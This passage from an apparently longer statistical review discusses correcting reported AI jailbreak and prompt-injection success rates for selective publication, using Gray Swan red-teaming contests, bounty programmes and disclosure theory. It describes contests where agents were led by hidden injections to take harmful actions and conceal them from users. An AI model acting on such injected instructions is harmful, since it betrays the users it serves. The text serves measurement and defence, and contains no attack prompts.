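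Critics saw the problem with the fail-safe number early. Heene (2010) recounts in *A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research* that Rosenthal and Rubin claimed in 1978 that it would take 65,000 hidden studies to cancel the 345 in their review. Elashoff replied that 345 would be enough if they were as negative as the published ones were positive. Another critic objected that the number ignores signs of bias in the data, such as a lopsided funnel plot. Heene still found 520 meta-analyses that used it between 1979 and 2008, with use still rising at the end of that period. *Stakeholder Pressure and Green Innovation*, a more recent meta-analysis, cites a fail-safe N of 4,029 as a sign of minimal publication bias.

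A version for attack success rates can avoid the flaw, because the worst a hidden attempt can do is fail. Suppose attackers report 60 successes in 100 attempts. The overall rate falls below 10% only if they left out more than 500 attempts (60/0.10 − 100). But an analyst who doesn't know how many people attacked the model can't tell whether 500 unreported attempts is a lot.

### Worst-case bounds

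If the number of unreported attempts is known, the analyst can calculate a range without assuming anything else. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes this as the starting point of *partial identification*, a branch of econometrics that narrows a quantity down to a range when the data can't determine a single value. The true rate is

(share reported × rate among reported) + (share unreported × rate among unreported),

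and only the last rate is unknown. It must lie between 0 and 100%.

Suppose attackers report 60 successes in 100 attempts and leave another 900 attempts unreported. The true success rate could be anywhere from 6% (60/1,000), if all 900 failed, to 96% (960/1,000), if all 900 succeeded. This range is 90 percentage points wide, equal to the share of attempts that went unreported. Collecting ten times as many reports wouldn't narrow the range if 90% of attempts still went unreported.

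The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, but later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. Manski answers that researchers should accept a wide range if that is all the data support, and then see which further assumptions they find credible. Stronger assumptions can narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

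A mild assumption can greatly narrow a worst-case range. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population for Covid-19, so the worst-case range for the infection rate was at least 99.5 percentage points wide. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. This cut the upper limit to 51.7%, even after allowing for false negatives.

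In the attack example, assuming that unreported attempts succeeded no more often than reported ones cuts the range to 6–60%. This assumption seems reasonable for hobbyists who like to show off successes, but less so for attackers who keep their best jailbreaks private or sell them to the developer. If their unreported attempts succeeded more often than the reported ones, the range is 60–96%.

Two incomplete records can also narrow the range if both measure the same rate. Suppose hobbyists report 60 successes in 100 attempts and hide 100 other attempts, while a developer's contractors report 20 successes in 100 attempts and hide 25 others. The first record gives a range of 30–80% and the second gives 16–36%, so the shared rate must lie between 30% and 36%. But hobbyists and contractors probably differ in skill, goals and judges. If so, they don't share a rate, and the narrower range is meaningless.

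### The Copas-Jackson bound

Most meta-analyses pool whole studies, often on scales without upper or lower limits, where the worst case would be infinite. Copas and Jackson found a finite bound in 2004 by assuming that results follow a normal distribution and that more precise studies are at least as likely to appear as less precise ones. If p is the share of all studies that became public, the bias in the pooled average is at most

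(Σ 1/σᵢ) / (Σ 1/σᵢ²) × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p.

The sums run over the public studies, and σᵢ² is the squared standard error of study i plus the variance of the true effects. φ is the standard normal density, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of that distribution lies. When every study has the same σ, the first factor is σ, and the bound equals the bias if only the highest results were published. The bound is then 0.80σ if half the studies are public and about 1.75σ if a tenth are.

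In the earlier example of 100 attacks whose true rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers published about nine, and the published average was 26 points too high. With p = 0.09, the bound is 1.80 × 15 = 27 points, slightly more than the actual bias. But the analyst sees only the nine published attacks, whose rates have a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that figure, the bound is only 9 points, about a third of the actual bias. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* acknowledges that the usual estimate of the standard deviation ignores selection, and recommends trying several values.

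The same paper finds that the assumption about precision can fail when publication depends on statistical significance. In a meta-analysis of 14 trials of corticosteroids for premature babies, a standard selection model gave a correction beyond the supposed worst case when the assumed share of published studies was below 40%. The paper's more general bound was mostly one to three times as wide as the original in simulations. Attack success rates can easily violate the assumption on the logit scale, where a preference for reporting rates near 100% makes the least precise results the most likely to appear.

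Medical researchers have adapted these methods to diagnostic tests, whose accuracy they measure with two proportions, the shares of sick and of healthy people whom the test classifies correctly. *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) extends the Copas-Jackson bound to such data. *A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for addressing publication bias in meta-analysis* (2024) models the counts with a binomial distribution, so the analyst doesn't have to add half a success to handle rates of 0% or 100%. The binomial model would suit attack reports better, but the analyst still has to assume what share of studies was published and what form the selection rule takes.

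### Dividing the odds

Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, assume that studies with a significant result in the favoured direction are η times as likely to be published as all others. To correct for this, the analyst gives each of the other studies η times its usual weight. As η grows, the corrected average approaches the average of those other studies alone, which is the worst case under this model.

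The method can show whether a conclusion would hold up under selective publication. In 75 studies of violent video games, the average correlation with aggressive behaviour was 0.15. The 27 unfavourable studies alone averaged 0.08, so no value of η could bring the average down to zero. The conclusion was less secure in a meta-analysis of 50 cancer drug trials, which had found a benefit and no significant publication bias by Egger's test. Mathur and VanderWeele calculated that an η of about 8 would remove the average benefit, and that an η of about 2 would make the confidence interval include zero benefit.

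For single attempts, the equivalent correction is the division of odds used in earlier examples. If attackers are r times as likely to report a success as a failure, then

true odds = reported odds / r.

A reported success rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If r = 10, the true odds are 9/10, or 0.9, which is a success rate of 0.9/1.9, or 47%. If r = 100, the true odds are 0.09, which is a success rate of 8%.

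| Reported rate | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 13% | 1.5% | 13.5 |
| 90% | 75% | 47% | 8% | 81 |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 50% | 891 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

A reported success rate of 100% stays at 100% for every r because there are no reported failures to give extra weight to. Mathur and VanderWeele's method likewise needs at least one unfavourable study. A perfect record is still sensitive to selective reporting. If 50 public attempts all succeeded, the underlying rate among reported attempts could plausibly be as low as 94%. Dividing the corresponding odds by r lowers that rate to 62% at r = 10 and 14% at r = 100. If attackers never report failures, r is infinite and the lower limit is zero.

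Each worst-case bound matches a value of r in this formula. With 60 successes in 100 reported attempts and 900 unreported ones, the lower limit of 6% occurs at r = 23.5. A larger r would require attackers to have reported more successes than they had. The upper limit of 96% occurs at r = 1/16, when failures are 16 times as likely to be reported as successes. An analyst who is confident that r lies between 1 and 5 can narrow the range from 6–96% to 23–60%.

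*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) uses a similar ratio for Covid-19, comparing infected and uninfected people's odds of getting tested. When only a small share of people get tested, its formula also reduces to dividing the odds of infection among those tested by this ratio. The paper corrects for testing errors as well. For attacks, if reporters see the judge's verdict before deciding what to post, the analyst has to correct for selection first and the judge's errors second. With a reported rate of 90%, r = 10, and a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, dividing the odds by r gives 47%, and correcting for the judge then gives 29%. In the reverse order, correcting for the judge raises 90% to 100%, and dividing the odds by any r leaves the rate at 100%.

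The corrected rate will still be too high if attackers also report more of their attempts with strong attacks than with weak ones.

### When a range is enough to decide

A developer can make a decision from a range of possible success rates if every value in it leads to the same choice. Suppose a developer will add a filter if the true success rate is above 10%. A reported rate of 90% justifies the filter unless successes are at least 81 times as likely to be reported as failures (r ≥ 81). A reported rate of 60% is much weaker evidence, since an r of 13.5 would bring it down to 10%. A developer whose threshold was 5% could decide even with a range of 6–96%.

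When the range includes the threshold, Manski recommends *minimax regret*, choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a filter would stop every attack but is as burdensome to the developer as a 20% attack success rate. Adding it is 14 points worse than leaving it out if the true rate is 6%, but leaving it out is 76 points worse than adding it if the true rate is 96%, so by this criterion the developer should add it. Minimax regret gives an answer even when the range is very wide, but it treats both extremes as equally serious possibilities. A developer with good reason to think that most unreported attempts failed might reasonably object.

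Comparisons between models are harder. Let r be the probability that a successful attack is reported divided by the probability that a failed one is. If attackers report success rates of 90% on one model and 60% on another, the first is still more vulnerable as long as r is the same for both. But if r is six times as large for the first model, the true rates are equal. That could happen if people rarely report failed attacks on a famous model but still write up failed attacks on an obscure one. If each r could be anywhere from 1 to 10, the true rates could be 47–90% and 13–60%, which overlap too much to rank the models.

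### Is r just a guess?

Nobody knows r, so an analyst can produce almost any answer by choosing it. Manski and Molinari make the related complaint that analysts doing sensitivity analysis often try several strong assumptions, none of which is realistic. An analyst who picks r = 10 and reports a true rate of 47% deserves this criticism.

Taking the reported rate at face value also assumes a value for r, which is 1. Manski says that the equivalent assumption, that data are missing at random, is rarely credible outside ideal experiments. For attackers who post mainly successes, it is almost certainly wrong. Stating a guess for r is better because readers can dispute it. Reporting the r at which the conclusion changes is better still because it requires no guess, although readers must still judge whether that value is plausible.

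Mathur and VanderWeele's estimates of η for 58 scientific meta-analyses offer some guidance. They average 1.17, with a 95th percentile of 3.5 overall and 9.9 in a collection on developmental psychology. The estimates come from a selection model with normally distributed effects, and the sample excluded meta-analyses with fewer than three unfavourable studies, where selection may have been worst. The estimates also describe whole studies, and η could be far higher for hobbyists' single prompts.

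Converting r into a number of unreported failures makes it easier to judge whether a value of r is plausible. If a record contains 90 successes and 10 failures, r = 10 implies at least 90 unreported failures and r = 100 implies at least 990. A small team with a fixed test plan is unlikely to have left 990 failures unreported, but thousands of people trying to jailbreak a popular chatbot could produce that many in an afternoon.

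## How corrections perform against complete records

A correction is hard to check without the missing results. But in a few fields, researchers later obtained a *complete record*, a log of all attempts including failures, and could compare the corrected figures with the real ones.

### Antidepressants

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval, so the FDA has results that never reached a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with the published literature. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that the researchers thought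 conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

The drugs also looked more effective in the published trials than in the FDA's data, with an average benefit over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations rather than 0.31.

Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, then tried to recover the FDA's figure from the journal data alone, using a regression similar to PET and PEESE. Shakil and Schimmack, in *Using the R-index to detect questionable research practices in SSRI studies*, give the result as 0.29 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.35), very close to the FDA's 0.31. Shakil and Schimmack's own method, which in effect kept only the 14 largest published trials, gave 0.34. On a page reproduced in *Contour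 enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis* (Palmer, Peters and colleagues, 2009), Moreno and colleagues report that trim-and-fill did less well than the regression. They also warn that this is a single dataset and that drug companies sponsored all the trials.

Conditions were also unusually good for a correction based on study size. There were about 50 published trials, all comparing a drug with a placebo. Selection depended strongly on statistical significance, and the effects were small enough to barely influence their own standard errors. When *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* split the same published data by drug, leaving about four trials for each, none of the 12 funnel plots looked lopsided, even though 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials were missing.

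Fluoxetine had no missing trials, but its effect was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. Some articles had reported their analyses selectively, and a method that fills in missing studies can't correct for that.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* has enough data to calculate how much such changes matter. It covers 105 antidepressant trials, of which the FDA considered 53 positive. Journals published 52 of those 53 trials and 25 of the other 52, but they reported ten of those 25 as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or changed which outcome counted as the main one. Suppose an analyst knew the exact reporting probabilities, 98% and 48%, and divided the published odds of a positive result by their ratio, 2.04. With the FDA's verdicts, the published odds are 52 to 25 and the corrected share of positive trials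 is 50%, which matches the FDA's count for all 105 trials. With the journals' verdicts, the odds are 62 to 15 and the corrected share is 67%. Attack researchers could cause the same error by choosing a judge or a success criterion after seeing the results.

Reporting habits also change. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study and found that journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials of newer antidepressants, compared with 11% for older ones. The average benefit of the newer drugs was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, a smaller exaggeration than for the older drugs. An analyst who estimated the reporting probabilities from the older trials would overcorrect the newer ones.

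### Replications, simulations and nudges

In psychology, the closest thing to a complete record is a large replication that several laboratories plan in advance and report regardless of the result. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared 15 published meta-analyses with such replications on the same questions. The average effect in the meta-analyses was almost three times as large. They applied trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model, but none of the three substantially improved the results.

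This test is harder than the antidepressant one, and perhaps unfair. A replication project normally repeats one version of an experiment, while a meta-analysis combines many versions that may have different true effects. Some of the gap could therefore remain even if every study had been public.

Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher sets the true effect. Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) compared the main correction methods on simulated psychology literatures with different amounts of publication bias, p-hacking and variation in true effects. No method was consistently best. They recommend reporting several corrections and asking which method's failure conditions are most likely to hold. For attack success rates, that would mean first asking how much the true rates vary, since this variation is so large.

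Two large "nudge units" in the United States gave DellaVigna and Linos (2022) a complete record of their government trials, 126 in total. A *nudge* is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter. The nudges in these trials raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. Using a selection model, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by the small size of the academic trials, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

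By that estimate, removing selective publication would lower the journals' average to about 3.6 points, still more than twice the units' average. The correction could be entirely accurate despite that gap, because the two groups tested different nudges. A complete record can check a correction only if both cover the same population of attempts. For the same reason, a log from a paid competition may be a poor check on what hobbyists do at home.

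### Chats, submissions and successes

A preliminary search found no study that applies a publication-bias correction to jailbreak reports, although one may exist. Researchers can still use competitions to work out what such corrections would do, because the organisers log every attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid prompt injections in material such as emails and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded if the AI agent reading the material took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply.

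Each attempt was a *chat*. After seeing how the agent responded, the participant could make a *submission*, a request for the judges to score that attempt. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission, but it would appear to be 100% to anyone who saw only the successful attacks.

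Dziemian and colleagues' 3.2% rate counts all 203,954 chats that participants didn't submit as failures, although nobody judged them. If they had all succeeded, the rate would be 78.3%. Assuming that unsubmitted chats succeeded no more often than submitted ones lowers this upper bound to 12.8%. That assumption seems safe, since participants saw the response before deciding whether to submit it and could win a prize. The true rate is probably near 3.2%, because the judges rejected 87% of submissions, which suggests that participants submitted nearly anything that looked promising and left few successes unsubmitted.

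Deciding to submit a chat resembles deciding to publish one, and here we can measure that decision. If participants submitted all their successes, they submitted 58,986 of 262,940 failures, or 22%. Successes were then 4.5 times as likely to be submitted as failures, which is the ratio r in the formula that divides the odds. Any successes among the unsubmitted chats would make r smaller, so 4.5 is a maximum. For public posts, r is probably much higher, because hobbyists gain nothing from posting failed attempts, whereas contestants can submit doubtful ones at little risk.

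Now suppose an analyst has only the submissions, or only the successes, and doesn't know how many chats there were.

| Correction | From submissions (12.8%) | From successes (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on study size | Unreliable, because size depends on how hard people tried | Nothing to fit, since every rate is 100% |
| Step at statistical significance | Hardly any change | No change |
| Dividing the odds by r | 3.2% if r = 4.5, but 4.7% if r = 3 and 1.4% if r = 10 | 100% for every finite r |
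| Worst-case range | Above 0% to almost 100% | Above 0% to 100% |

Dividing the odds by r is the only correction that gets from 12.8% to 3.2%, but the submissions don't contain the value of r it needs. A rough guess is still useful, because any r from 2 to 10 gives a corrected rate between 1.4% and 6.8%, which is closer to 3.2% than the uncorrected 12.8% is. Knowing the number of chats would help even more, since it sets the lower limit at 3.2%.

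The top 50 participants also accounted for about 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. They averaged roughly 152 successes each, compared with 2.5 for the other 414. An analyst with only the successes might use a zero-truncated model to estimate how many participants never succeeded. If the model assumes the same expected number of successes for everyone, it will predict that practically nobody failed completely, because the average is at least 18.6 per person. That is very hard to believe when most participants averaged only 2.5.

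This concentration also makes the published margins of error too small. For scenarios in which agents used tools such as email or online shops, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Getting an interval that narrow requires counting tens of thousands of attempts as independent, although many came from the same people reusing the same ideas. A contest with a different top 50 could easily produce a rate outside that interval.

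### What the successes alone can show

The organisers fixed the list of scenarios in advance, so readers can count the broken scenarios from the successful attacks alone. In the main part of the contest, participants broke Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%). *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), leads with a similar finding, that participants broke every model at least once.

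Converting this coverage into a one-shot rate gives a poor estimate, even when the number of attempts is known. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 chats, or 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 35% coverage would imply a one-shot rate of about 0.13%, but the actual rate was 0.5%. The estimate is about a quarter of the actual rate because the formula assumes that all scenarios are equally vulnerable, while the successes were concentrated in the easier ones.

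Repeating the successful attacks doesn't recover the one-shot rate either. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of 2,679 successes, and on the Claude and GPT models at least half of the attacks worked again. Suppose 6.4% of all attacks work half the time and the rest never work. The one-shot rate is then 3.2%. If 64% of attacks work half the time instead, the one-shot rate is 32%. Half of the successes will repeat in both cases, so to tell them apart the researchers would also need to rerun a sample of failures.

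The reruns also show that testing models with attacks already filtered for success can raise the measured rate by different amounts for different models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the filtered attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for all chats in the contest. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 8.5% in the contest. The odds rose about fivefold for Claude and ninefold for Gemini, so dividing by a single r can't restore both rates. The order of the models changed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the contest, but Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) were more vulnerable to the filtered attacks.

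The 3.2% average over all 13 models combines rates that range from 0.5% to 8.5%. It would change if participants divided their chats among the models differently, even if no model became easier to attack.

### Two rates from one competition

An earlier Gray Swan contest shows how easily the denominator can be omitted. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. Gray Swan (2025) published the number of successes and chats for each model in a results snapshot. The totals are 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%, and rates for individual models range from 1.47% to 6.49%.

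The full paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports an overall success rate of 12.7% in a table. The text defines this rate as successes divided by "user sessions", which would normally mean chats. But 12.7% can't be a share of chats, because the highest rate for any model is 6.49% and an average weighted by chats can't exceed that.

The paper doesn't state the denominator for the 12.7% rate, but it is most likely submissions. That would imply about 489,000 submissions, or 27% of chats, close to the 25% in the 2026 contest, which also had almost the same rate per submission. A plain average over the 44 scenarios doesn't fit the rest of the table, which gives 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent and 27.1% for attacks hidden in other material. If each scenario counts as one type or the other, the average is 12.5% with 14 hidden-attack scenarios and 13.0% with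 15, so no whole number of them gives 12.7%.

The difference matters because readers repeat the number without its denominator. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average, though its chart of the models shows no rate above 6.7%. An analyst who compared that 12.7% with the 2026 contest's 3.2% would conclude that agents had become four times as resistant in a year. The rate per chat barely changed, from 3.5% to 3.2%. Even those two rates aren't comparable, because the models and scenarios differed and the second contest usually required the agent to hide what it had done.

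The results of both contests also depend on the judges. In 2025, automated judges scored the submissions first, and participants could appeal rejections to a stronger model and then to people at Britain's AI Security Institute. Appeals can recover successes that the judge missed, but no contestant has a reason to appeal a success that the judge wrongly accepted. The paper reports several wrongly accepted successes. In one, the task was to make an agent write in French against its instructions, and the judge accepted a submission that had it repeat "week-end" 100 times.

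### Correcting a table with nothing missing

Gray Swan's 2025 results also allow a direct test of the size-based corrections. The snapshot lists all 22 models, so a good correction should leave the average near 3.5%.

Treat each model as one study. On the percentage scale, weighting by precision gives an average success rate of 2.92% and an average standard error of 0.0558 percentage points. PET's line has a slope of 59.6, far steeper than chance would explain, so the corrected rate is

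2.92 − 59.6 × 0.0558 ≈ −0.4%.

A success rate can't be negative. Part of the problem is that a rate determines its own standard error, but the usual remedy, replacing the standard error with 1/√n, doesn't help. It gives 0.1% with all 22 models and −8.6% without the two that joined near the end of the contest.

The remedy fails because the number of chats depends on how hard a model was to break. The three models with the lowest success rates drew between 98,000 and 119,000 chats each, while the three with the highest drew between 57,000 and 76,000. Gray Swan ranked participants by unique breaks, so someone who had already broken a model in one scenario had less reason to keep attacking it there. Participants probably spent longer on the models that were harder to break. Smaller tests therefore had higher success rates, the same pattern that would appear if someone had suppressed small tests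 with low success rates.

PET also fails when results are missing. If Gray Swan had published results for only the ten models with success rates above 4%, the pooled rate would be 4.8%, which is too high. PET would lower it to about 0.9%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. A selection model with a step at statistical significance would leave the 4.8% almost unchanged, because all 22 rates are at least 18 standard errors above zero and significance did not determine which ones were missing.

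A correction for test size that is estimated from one contest may not work in another. In the 2025 contest, larger tests tended to have lower success rates. In the 2026 contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate and drew about 19,600 chats, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest and drew about 12,000, so the larger of those two tests had the higher rate.

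## Reporters who choose strategically

Gray Swan logged every chat in its contests, whether or not participants wanted it seen. Outside such contests, people who attack models choose what to publish and can gain or lose from that choice. Most corrections assume that the probability of reporting a result depends only on the result, that stronger results are more likely to be reported, that all reporters follow the same rule, and that reporters won't change their behaviour once they know about the correction. Reporters' incentives give reasons to doubt all of these assumptions.

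### What reporters gain by publishing

An attacker who makes money from a working jailbreak has a reason to keep it private, because the developer will probably fix the weakness once it becomes public. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls information proprietary if disclosing it reduces the value of a firm's future cash flows. A profitable jailbreak fits this definition, and the stronger it is, the more its owner loses by publishing it. The probability that a jailbreak is reported may therefore rise with its success rate up to a point and then fall.

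Suppose attackers develop 100 attacks on a model. Sixty succeed 5% of the time, 30 succeed 50% of the time and ten succeed 95% of the time, for an average of 27.5%. The attackers publish 10% of the weak attacks and 60% of the medium ones, and keep all the strong ones private. The public sees 24 attacks with an average success rate of 39% and a maximum of 50%. The average is 11 points too high, while the maximum is 45 points too low. If the attackers had published half of the weak attacks instead, the public average would be 22%, which is too low, so even the direction of the bias in the average is unclear. Reweighting the public results can't recover the ten strong attacks, because none of them are public.

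A developer's fix can also mislead an analyst who repeats published attacks, because Andrews and Kasy's method compares original results with repeats and assumes that conditions haven't changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts with a 20% success rate, 106 of the 132 published successes failed when repeated, and about 35 published failures succeeded. If the developer had blocked every published success before the repeat, all 132 would have failed. The estimated ratio of the reporting probabilities would have risen from 3 to 3.75, and the corrected success rate would have fallen from 20% to 17%.

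Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and one of its four components is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score on this component, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Public jailbreaks would therefore tend to have higher ratings than private ones, even if attackers chose at random which to post.

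Bounty hunters report to the developer instead of the public. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five questions on biological safety. A confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced that this would become a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Secrecy makes sense for attacks that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it hides failed attempts as well as successful ones. OpenAI also invites vetted specialists and screens other applicants, so the missing attempts probably come from unusually skilled people. The probability that an attempt is publicly reported therefore depends more on who made it than on whether it succeeded.

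A security firm's customers worry about attacks, so a test in which every attack on a famous new model succeeded is good advertising. A test in which the model refused everything is much less useful to the firm, unless the model was running the firm's own filter. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported a 100% attack success rate on DeepSeek R1. This incentive favours that kind of result, but the result doesn't show that anyone withheld others.

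Developers want to reassure customers and regulators. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, looked for public safety figures on ten models and found single-attempt success rates for seven, but 100-attempt rates for only two. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with both, and its scores correspond to success rates of 5% for one attempt and 63% for 100. They warn that such figures come from different test procedures, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who sees only single-attempt rates could badly underestimate what a persistent attacker can do. The missing figures don't prove that developers hid anything, since some may never have run the longer and more expensive test.

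### What silence means

Economists have a theory of how an audience should interpret missing information. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a market in which buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable. Grossman made a related argument the same year. Their reasoning implies that sellers will end up disclosing everything, a process economists call *unravelling*.

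Suppose five developers have tested their models and found attack success rates of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Each can publish its true rate or stay silent, and buyers know that all five have results. If all five stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50%, for each model. The developers with 10% and 30% would do better by publishing. Buyers would then assume 70% for the three remaining models, so the developer with 50% would publish too. The average for the last two would be 80%, so the developer with 70% would also publish. Buyers could then work out that the last model has a rate of 90%, so its developer would gain nothing by staying silent.

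If attack reports worked like this, selective disclosure would do little harm, because readers could treat silence as the worst possible result. Vague claims wouldn't help developers either, since readers would take "below 20%" to mean 20%. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows that the argument can fail if there is no worst possible result for the audience to assume. Success rates do have a worst possible result, because they can't exceed 100%.

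The requirement that buyers know a result exists is harder to meet. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm their business. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. As Hummel and colleagues explain, a manager with bad news can then stay silent, and investors will think the firm is in better shape than it is.

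To see how this stops the unravelling, suppose there are 100 developers and half of them have never tested their models. The other 50 have, with ten at each of the five success rates. The untested models also average 50%, but nobody outside a company knows whether it has run a test. The 30 developers with rates of 10, 30 or 50% publish, and the 20 with 70 or 90% stay silent. The average rate for the 70 silent developers is

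(50 × 50% + 20 × 80%) / 70 ≈ 58.6%.

If readers assume this rate, no developer has a reason to switch between publishing and staying silent, because one with a rate of 70% looks better by staying silent and one with 50% looks better by publishing. The published rates average 30%, although the true average is 50%. An analyst who knew that 50 developers had run tests could conclude that 20 results were missing. Without that number, the analyst couldn't distinguish this case from one in which only 30 developers ran tests and all of them published.

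It is hard to tell why a developer hasn't published a result, even for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined documentation for the 500 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of these, 376 had safety-specific fields, but the safety sections often contained only general warnings and didn't describe a test. How much a card covered depended mainly on the developer's habits and had almost no relation to the model's popularity. A missing attack success rate may therefore mean that the developer doesn't usually publish one, so readers who assume the worst would often be wrong.

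Similarly, a lack of public jailbreaks would be good evidence of robustness only if readers knew that many attackers had tried and that all of them wanted credit.

Developers with different aims may also hide different results. Hummel and colleagues predict that a manager who only wants a high share price will withhold extremely bad news and disclose moderately bad news. A manager whose interests are closer to investors' will do the reverse. By analogy, a developer that only wants to look safe would hide its worst test results, while one that also wants users to take precautions might publish the worst and leave out the middling ones. Hummel and colleagues say this prediction still needs testing. If it is right, results could be missing from the middle of the range, and a selection model that assumes the reporting probability only rises or only falls with the success rate would not fit.

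### How people respond to missing information

Experiments suggest that people are less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, participants played a game in pairs. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

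In the example with five developers, receivers like these might keep assuming a rate of 50% for every silent developer. The developers with rates of 70% and 90% would then stay silent even though everyone knew they had results. Readers of attack reports rarely get the feedback that would correct this mistake, because withheld results usually stay private.

Most developers could report more than one measure, which may make readers' mistakes worse. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment that raised the number of facts a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one fact, but receivers did not become more sceptical about the undisclosed fact. A reader of a system card may likewise see a single-attempt success rate and not wonder why there is no rate for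 100 attempts.

A red team can also mislead readers by showing them only selected examples. Five genuine transcripts of successful attacks mean something different if the red team chose them from ten attempts than if it chose them from a thousand. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of choice, in which senders picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results matched the main qualitative predictions of the paper's theory, which treats choosing evidence and concealing it as separate problems.

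### Hidden scores on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena provides evidence that developers leave out results when a test allows it, although it measures user preference, not resistance to attack. Besides Meta's private tests before Llama 4's release, Singh and colleagues found ten private models from Google and another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories and believe only some developers knew they could test privately.

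Different developers therefore followed different reporting rules on the same test. A laboratory that submitted a single public model could not withhold its score, while Meta could leave its lower scores unpublished. A correction that assumes one rule for everyone would lower the laboratory's score too much and Meta's too little. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several versions and publishing only the best.

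It is less clear how much real companies gained. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of other companies' private models, and the paper gives two figures for its simulated gain, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20. Hiding the scores of versions that are never released is also less serious than hiding a successful jailbreak of a model people are using.

### Averaging two opposite biases

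Ulurmak and Kurban argue that attack papers and developer reports may be biased in opposite directions. Successful new attacks are attractive to publish, while failed ones may remain private. Developers may emphasise the defences they evaluated and leave out attacks they didn't run or results that are difficult to disclose. Ulurmak and Kurban offer this as a caution about the literature and don't measure either bias.

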